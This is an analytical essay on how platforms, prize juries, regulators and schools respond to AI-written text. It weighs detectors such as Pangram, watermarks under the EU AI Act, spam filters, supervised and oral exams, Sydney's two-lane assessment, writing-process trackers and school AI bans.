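On online platforms, the weaker party is arguably the reader, who may be paying for a person's writing and cannot check who wrote it. McPhee (2026) reported in *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* that Substack, which hosts newsletters, added a button on July 21, 2026 that runs a post through Pangram and shows the percentage of AI text. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, said the problem was a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get. According to Net Influencer, the scan needs more than 100 words and runs only when someone asks for it. Writers can scan their drafts first, publish a statement about how they work, and flag or remove results they think are wrong.

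The ghostwriter Alice Lemee objected in 404 Media's *Substackers say new AI detection tool is a witch hunt* that detectors are "wildly inaccurate" and that one false accusation could ruin a writer's reputation. The claim about accuracy is out of date for Pangram, but the worry about reputations is fair, because anyone can scan everything a writer publishes. At Pangram's own false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a writer with 500 posts would have about a 5% chance of having at least one wrongly flagged as AI. The risk would be higher for someone who writes like an LLM, and the shortest posts are the hardest to classify.

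The newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out that Substack had told writers to post often for three years, and that now, when a reader runs the scan, the writer bears the consequences while the platform risks nothing. Writers can remove a result, which limits the harm to honest writers, but people who did use AI may be able to remove theirs too.

Relying on writers' honesty has also failed. The moderators of the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, required authors to disclose AI use. Some who had barely used it wrote needless disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it heavily. In July the moderators switched to automatic labels based on Pangram scores. They had found Pangram remarkably accurate, though they judged this by their own impression of the posts.

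Agents of Influence's *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* argues that the label "made with AI" is a stand-in for what readers care about, whether a person meaningfully wrote the piece. The label is a poor guide to that when a writer dictates original ideas to a chatbot, as it was for Hullman's type C authors.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The 2026 prize drew 7,806 entries, and all entrants had to confirm that their stories were their own work, written without AI help. In May the magazine Granta published the five regional winners, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the story through Pangram "off a hunch" and it scored 100%, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. His post about it on Bluesky spread quickly. Nazir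 denied using AI and said childhood memories had inspired the story.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines. It concluded that the winners had not used AI in their stories and named Nazir the overall winner (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). Granta ended its partnership with the prize during the dispute.

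A score of 100% from Pangram is strong evidence on the kinds of prose that researchers have tested, but those tests can't rule out rare errors, and the risk of error could be higher for a writer with an unusual style. The foundation also had notes, outlines and drafts, which detectors don't examine, and found that they supported Nazir's account. Software can fake a version history, but documents that fit together are much harder to invent.

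*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) describes how, after the accusation against one story, Pangram was used on every winning story since 2012 without the writers' permission. It detected at least some AI in two more. Kejera fears that detectors are biased against non-standard English. The evidence for this bias comes from other detectors in 2023, and the newer tests didn't examine Caribbean or African fiction separately, so the question is open.

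Nobody running the prize had asked for a detector, but one reader with a subscription to one started a dispute that the writers and the foundation had to deal with. The Caine Prize, for African short fiction, went through something similar in November, when it confirmed Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as its winner after a review found "no evidence" of generative AI, according to Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026).

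### The EU's duty to mark AI content

Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise the output as AI-generated or manipulated. Tools that only help with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged are exempt. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for systems that came onto the market from that date, and on December 2 for those already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL.

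This divides the work more fairly than Substack's approach, because the companies that profit from AI text have to make it recognisable. An honest writer is also less likely to be wrongly accused because of a watermark than because of a judgement about style, since a person would almost never produce a watermark by accident. But readers can't see a machine-readable mark without a checker. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that the Act puts duties on providers and on the people or organisations that use AI, but none on platforms as such. Substack therefore doesn't have to look for the marks or show them to anyone.

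Separately, Article 50(4) requires those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newsletter writer who has a chatbot draft a political column, checks it and publishes it under their own name probably doesn't have to label it under EU law, even though Pangram might score it as 100% AI-generated.

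## When technical fixes work, and how the alternatives compare

Detectors, grading engines and watermarks are all technical fixes, and some technical fixes have worked extremely well. Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University tried to explain why in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes*, an opinion piece in Nature in December 2008. They compared vaccines with the teaching of reading. Societies value both and pay for research on both, but vaccines have sharply reduced disease, while no method of teaching children to read has won lasting acceptance. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out the rules they drew from this comparison:

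1. The technology must largely contain the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution. A vaccine controls almost every variable that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system.
2. People must be able to judge the effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Doctors, parents, insurers and regulators can then coordinate without first settling their other differences.
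3. Research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccines had such a core two centuries ago, before anyone understood why they worked.

Sarewitz and Nelson thought that research on a problem that fails these rules may still be worth funding, but that nobody should promise quick results from it.

*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz) argues that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress, and are most useful for ruling out unpromising routes. It proposes that experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule and then combine the scores so that a complete failure on one rule brings the total to zero. One simple way is to multiply them. A tool that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 then gets 0.08, while one that scores 0.6 on every rule gets 0.22, so one serious weakness matters more than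 several moderate ones. But a low score should be treated only as a warning, because Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no theory to guide him and no technical core to build on, and it would have scored close to zero.

### Essay detection, grading and spam filtering

The table applies the rules to the email spam filter, which most people use every day without complaint, and to two responses to AI in schools.

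| Rule | Essay detection | Automated grading | Spam filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains cause and effect | For finding AI text, yes; for getting students to write, only through fear of being caught | For saving markers' time, yes; for teaching writing, only if students use the comments | Yes, since removing the message solves the recipient's problem |
| Clear criteria | In tests, yes; with a real essay, the teacher may never learn the truth | For one-point corrections, yes; for essays, trained readers disagree | Mostly, since recipients can report mistakes |
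| Proven technical core | For unaltered text, since about 2025; for humanized text, unsettled | Older engines, yes; LLM graders are newer and less consistent | Yes, after decades of use |

Essay detection does worst on cause and effect. Even if a detector identified every AI-written essay, the students it deterred would still have to write, and the students it caught would not have learned anything yet. The critics of 2023 were right about the technical core at the time, but they are now partly wrong because Pangram's error rates on ordinary prose are good enough to build on. However, the technical core was not the main weakness.

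The criteria for judging a detector are a subtler problem. A company can test its detector on essays whose origin it knows, but a teacher who receives a flag often can't check it, so the company never learns about many of its mistakes. Teachers also disagree about whether students may use AI to polish their writing. Sarewitz and Nelson thought a good fix solves a problem while letting people keep their different values, as Pielke explains in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*. People who agree on little else can take the same vaccine, but a school has to settle the disagreement over polishing before it can use a detector to enforce a rule.

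Whether automated grading works depends on what the school wants from it. Texas's engine meets all three rules if the state wants cheaper scores for sentence corrections. When a teacher wants students to think harder about an argument, the program supplies comments, and the benefit depends on what students do with them.

In this respect the software resembles a mask more than a vaccine. In *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Sarewitz called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar". How well a mask works depends on how and where people wear it and how close they stand to others. He wrote that the tools for studying masks had advanced greatly, but the uncertainty about their benefits had changed little in a century.

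### Why the race against spam is worth running

Spam filtering shows that an arms race doesn't necessarily make a tool pointless. Spammers, like students, have used LLMs. According to Columbia University, researchers there, at the University of Chicago and at the security company Barracuda Networks estimated that LLMs wrote at least 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025. The estimate was at least 14% for business email compromise attacks, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get money. The attackers mostly used AI to correct their language and produce many versions of one message. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that this makes spam harder to detect.

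Gmail's defenses have kept up. 9to5Google's *Gmail's latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reported that an LLM trained on spam and phishing helped Gmail block 20% more spam than before. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, users reported 35% fewer scams than the previous year. Google also says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute (*Email that keeps your private information safe*). If both figures hold, at most about 10,000 unwanted messages a minute get through, or roughly one every six months for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users.

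These are Google's own figures, and it can count only the spam that it or its users recognise. It gives no rate for genuine messages that land in the spam folder, which are the equivalent of false accusations. Users still benefit greatly from the filter, for reasons specific to email, even though the race with spammers will never end.

A spam filter's mistake usually does little harm, because the recipient can retrieve the message from the spam folder. Hullman's reasoning about conference papers can be used to compare spam filtering with accusing students of cheating. If a wrong flag is k times as bad as a missed one, the software should act alone only when the probability that the flag is right exceeds k/(k+1). If losing a genuine email for a while is 20 times as bad as seeing one piece of spam, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. If wrongly convicting a student is 500 times as bad as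 missing a cheat, the threshold is 500/501, or 99.8%. On Turnitin's own error rates, about 97% of its flags at Washington State would have been right if a fifth of the papers were AI-written. That is above the threshold for the spam filter but well below the threshold for convicting a student without other evidence.

The filter also does a job that no person could, since nobody can sort 10 million emails a minute by hand. A teacher has to read 30 essays anyway, so a detector adds suspicion to work the teacher is already doing. And a spam filter doesn't accuse anyone the recipient has to keep working with. Most spammers are anonymous, and recipients want them gone, whereas a teacher wants the student to stay and learn to write.

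Filters compare less favorably with the alternatives for business email compromise, where a single convincing message can cost a company a lot of money. A filter that catches nearly all of these messages may still not be enough, so a careful company will also phone a supplier before paying into a new account.

Spam filters are a good model for using AI against AI where errors do little harm and can be reversed, as when a platform lowers the ranking of AI-written posts. They would be a bad model for a misconduct procedure, where an error can do serious harm that is hard to undo.

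### Supervised exams

Schools that give up on detectors need another way to know what a student can do. The simplest is an exam in a room with no phones, written by hand or on a locked-down computer. It meets the cause-and-effect rule well, because students can't use an AI they can't reach. But there is little direct evidence for it. The Office for Students found that students can often use AI to do well in unsupervised assessments. That is a reason to supervise, but it doesn't show that a two-hour exam measures what a month of coursework did. A student can't research a topic or revise a long argument in two hours.

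Exams take less staff time than critics of detection sometimes fear. Suppose a course has 300 students, marking a script or essay takes 15 minutes, one invigilator can watch 50 students, and an oral exam lasts half an hour, with the mark given at the end.

| Assessment | Supervision or questioning | Marking | Total staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home essay | 0 hours | 75 hours | 75 hours |
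| Two-hour written exam | 12 hours | 75 hours | 87 hours |
| Oral exam, one examiner | 150 hours | included | 150 hours |
| Oral exam, two examiners | 300 hours | included | 300 hours |

On these assumptions, the written exam takes only 16% more time than the essay. The assumptions leave out exam rooms, which a university may not have enough of if every course needs one in the same week, and the separate rooms and extra time that some disabled students need.

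Most of the remaining disadvantages fall on students. Someone who took an online degree because they live far from a campus may have to travel. A student with a job or small children loses the freedom to work at night, and one who writes slowly because of a disability or a second language does worse under a time limit than at home. School pupils don't have to make an extra trip, but writing in class takes up lesson time.

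### Oral exams by people

A teacher who asks a student to explain and justify a decision in a project quickly learns whether the student understands it. In one of the complaints in England and Wales, a dissertation viva revealed a student's undeclared AI use.

Giving oral exams to 36 students at New York University would have taken a teacher about 13 hours, so the course used an AI instead. More than half of the students who answered the survey there preferred a written exam to an oral one, whether given by a person or an AI. But they had just been examined by a voice agent with several faults, and they were not judging human examiners from direct experience.

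Speaking under pressure is harder for students with anxiety or a stammer and for those working in a second language. Examiners also know whom they are questioning, so a university can't mark an oral exam anonymously, as it can a written one. Each conversation differs, and without a recording a student who appeals has little evidence. Delay makes these problems worse, as one of the international students who complained to the OIA found.

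Holding the oral exam by video helps distant students but makes it a less reliable check. In April 2025, the University of Sydney (2025) showed its staff examples of what AI could do, including helping a candidate during an online oral exam.

### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney has gone further than most in building supervision into a general plan. It traces the work to a 2023 post about what to do with assessments "if we can't out-design or out-run AI". The answer, summarised in the university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, is to divide all assessment into two lanes.

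Lane 1 assessments are secure, meaning that students do them in person and under supervision to verify what each has learned. Examiners decide whether to allow AI, and supervision lets them enforce the decision. Lane 2 assessments are open and unsupervised. Students may use AI in them, and the purpose is practice and feedback. University of Sydney slides list 13 types of secure assessment and 16 types of open assessment, and state that teachers may not ban or restrict AI in the open lane.

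Sydney's approach works mainly because it allows AI in open assignments. Enforcing a ban on AI in take-home essays requires a detector or a confession, and then a hearing. Sydney bans AI only in rooms where it can enforce the ban, so it doesn't need a detector for open assignments. Honest students no longer compete with classmates who break the rule, because those assignments have no rule against AI. Curtin reached a similar position when it turned off Turnitin's detector.

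Sydney uses secure assessment mainly at the level of the degree programme and open assessment mainly at the level of the course. It therefore doesn't have to hold an exam for everything it teaches, but staff in different courses must agree on which skills to verify and when. The work has taken years. Staff had to sort their assessments into the new categories for the second semester of 2025 and again for 2026, match each programme's aims to its assessments, and redesign many of the assessments.

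It is too early to tell whether the new categories leave Sydney's graduates knowing more than they otherwise would. One risk is that a student relies on AI throughout the open lane and then fails the next secure assessment, when it is too late to practise. Sydney tells teachers to teach students how to learn alongside AI, which is a sensible aim but hard to check.

themindfile, in *The off-ramp*, calls the approach disingenuous and unethical, and expects it to roll back inclusive education. If only secure assessments can justify the award of a degree, then what counts is again the supervised task that many disabled students find hardest, while the flexible tasks that suited them become exercises. The objection has force, because it identifies who pays for security. The University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* does take account of how adjustments apply to each type of assessment,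 and a secure task need not be a timed exam. A practical demonstration or a supervised studio session would also qualify if someone is present. How much this helps depends on whether departments use the wider range or fall back on exams, which are easier to run.

Distance learners are harder to assess securely. Australian Catholic University's *Core principles*, which adapt Sydney's scheme with permission, allow supervision online and by technology as well as by people. This lets students who can't travel use the secure lane, but it also makes possible the cheating that Sydney showed its staff. A university that responds with software that watches students through a webcam has returned to the kind of technical fix it was trying to avoid.

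### Records of how a student wrote

Process evidence consists of drafts, version histories and conversations that show how someone made a work. Accused students have offered it for years, the Commonwealth Foundation relied on it to clear a prize-winner, and NeurIPS demanded it from authors. Writing-process trackers now collect it automatically in the word processor, recording what a student types, deletes and pastes, and how long it takes.

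Records such as version histories have one clear advantage over a detector, since a student and a teacher can look at them together and discuss them, though autotypers already fake them. The best measured result is the drop in AI prose in Reagle's course, but Reagle combined version histories with a detector and penalties, so how much the histories contributed is unknown.

Version histories are much better at supporting a student than at accusing one. Suppose 20 students in a class of 100 used AI against the rules, 95% of the honest students have a full history, and 30% of the others fake one. Then 76 of the 82 students with a full history are honest, but so are 4 of the 18 without one.

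| | Has a full history | Has none |
|---|---|---|
| 80 honest students | 76 | 4 |
| 20 who used AI | 6 | 14 |

Of the 82 students who can show a history, 76 are honest, so showing one raises the probability that a student is honest from 80% to 93%. But if the teacher treats a missing history as proof of cheating, 4 of the 18 accused students (22%) are innocent. The proportions are invented, but some honest students will always lack a history. They may draft by hand, dictate because of a disability, write on a phone during a break at work, or paste in text from another program. A tracker records all of these as a sudden block of text, as it does a paragraph from a chatbot.

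These tools can become surveillance as easily as a detector can, and arguably more easily. A detector analyses the essay that the student chose to hand in, while a tracker also records the sentences the student deleted and that they were working at three in the morning. Zeleny, who supervises part-time instructors, has encouraged them to use a monitoring app that advertises its use in more than 10,000 school districts. AfroTech reports that Zeleny told The Washington Post, "Is it surveillance? Yes, I think obviously." Zeleny had told the instructors that the app was a Band-Aid and not a solution.

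Much depends on who holds the version history. A student who keeps their own and decides whether to show it has a defence. If the university collects everyone's by default, it has a file on how each student works, which it can search for anything it later considers suspicious.

The oldest alternative to a detector is for teachers to judge the writing themselves, but admissions officers did badly at this. Practice with LLMs may make a large difference. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) cites an experiment with five people who often use LLMs for writing. Their majority vote misclassified only one of 300 non-fiction articles, and paraphrasing and humanizing didn't fool them. But a school can't put five practised readers on every essay, and a student has as much trouble contesting their impression as a detector's score.

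### Banning AI from schools

On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States withdrew the AI instead. New York City barred generative AI for one school year for students up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The ban affected about 600,000 students, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Hours later, Los Angeles barred all its students, an estimated 378,000, from using it on the district's devices, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). Until then, Los Angeles students aged 13 or older could use approved tools after a course in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive.

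Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's chancellor wanted to embrace it, and that August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules. Organised parents and teachers support the new bans, and Mills Rodrigo expects them to resist another reversal.

The aim is broader than stopping cheating. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). The city is turning off the AI in more than 38 previously allowed programs and dropping any product whose AI it can't turn off. High schools may apply for one of five supervised pilots, which allow at most 45 minutes of use a week. Every high school student must take two short lessons on AI.

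New York's policy also limits adults. Under New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, staff may use AI to plan lessons, but not for grading, behaviour monitoring or decisions about students. Read literally, this would also rule out punishing a student because of a detector's score, which is a more direct rejection of robot solutionism than most institutions have made.

Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, notes that students can still use ChatGPT and similar tools at home on their own devices, so a school ban does little about homework essays unless teachers move the writing into class. Bans are also hard to apply inside school. Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford, told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that generative AI is hard to separate from the software around it. For example, Google Search shows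 AI summaries by default. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with these summaries, but students who see them in their search results will still read them.

Enforcing a ban on AI adds surveillance. The software that blocks AI on Los Angeles students' laptops and tablets also records how long they use each app, to the second, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026).

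Neither ban has measured results yet. New York's advisers are due to report in April 2027, and a Los Angeles committee must make recommendations by the end of the school year. The effects will be hard to measure because each district applied its ban everywhere at once, leaving no similar schools in the district without a ban for comparison. New York plans a limited evaluation of its pilots, but schools volunteer for them and may differ from those that don't. Mamdani said he had yet to see an independent study showing that AI benefits younger pupils, which is a fair reason for caution. Axios describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding gains from AI tutors and others linking AI-assisted essays to weaker critical thinking.

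Bans disadvantage some pupils more than others. New York has anticipated the most obvious harm by exempting the assistive technology in disabled pupils' support plans and keeping necessary tools available to those learning English. Lee expects odd, unforeseen cases. Marina and colleagues argue that bans favour pupils who speak English at home, are good with computers or can pay for their own AI, since determined students will get around the bans. This is plausible for homework, but they offer no measurements, and supervised writing in class would reduce the advantage.

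Kelly Clancy, who leads a group of New York parents, told Klein that it is a "lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. She also thinks restrictions push companies to remove the worst features from their products. A district that buys software for hundreds of thousands of pupils can put pressure on companies in a way that a single teacher with a detector can't.

### Changing what teachers assess

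The critics prefer to change the task. If students learn by doing the writing, teachers should reward that work and not only the finished essay. Marina and colleagues also cite research in which people who looked up one topic online became overconfident about unrelated ones. That research was about search engines, but an AI that writes the whole answer could plausibly have a stronger effect.

Cherie Shields, a high school teacher in Oregon, had students use ChatGPT to outline an essay comparing two short stories and then write the essay by hand. Other teachers ask for an original draft and an AI-corrected version, with the student's comments on what the AI got wrong. Some mark students on their progress from an early sample written in class. Zeleny built a chatbot called "Confrontational Parent" that argues with students about banning books so that they practise defending a position with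 evidence. Instructors can read the whole conversation.

Several of these ideas depend on weaknesses that AI no longer has. Teachers could set essays on news too recent for the AI's training data, but chatbots can now search the web. They could also give very detailed instructions, or require exactly 10 words from a list of 20, but current models follow such instructions easily. This is what Sydney meant in concluding that teachers can't out-design AI. Marking progress has a different flaw, since a student can do badly on the first sample on purpose. The tasks that remain most effective include a part that students do in the room, as Shields's did.

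*Beyond Detection* is a discussion paper and doesn't test whether students learn more from any of these tasks. Redesigned assignments therefore have weaker evidence behind them than the best detectors do, but it is harder to show that students think better than to show that a detector can recognise AI text. Sarewitz and Nelson use teaching as their example of a problem where such evidence is hard to get.

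Redesigning assignments also takes time that many teachers don't have. If a teacher replaces one essay, which takes 15 minutes to mark, with ten weekly paragraphs at three minutes each, the marking for a class of 30 doubles from 7.5 hours to 15. Part-time staff may not be paid for the extra hours.

Defenders of detection can fairly add that students are cheating now. A student who began a three-year degree at Sydney in early 2023 would have taken most of it before the new categories applied, and Sydney moved faster than many universities. While a university changes its assessments, a detector with very few false positives can give teachers a reason to talk to students they would otherwise overlook. This is the kind of breathing space Weinberg wanted from a fix. Sydney set its staff deadlines by semester, but Morozov's worry that an easy remedy will use up the will to reform is harder to dismiss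 when a university has no deadline for new assessments.
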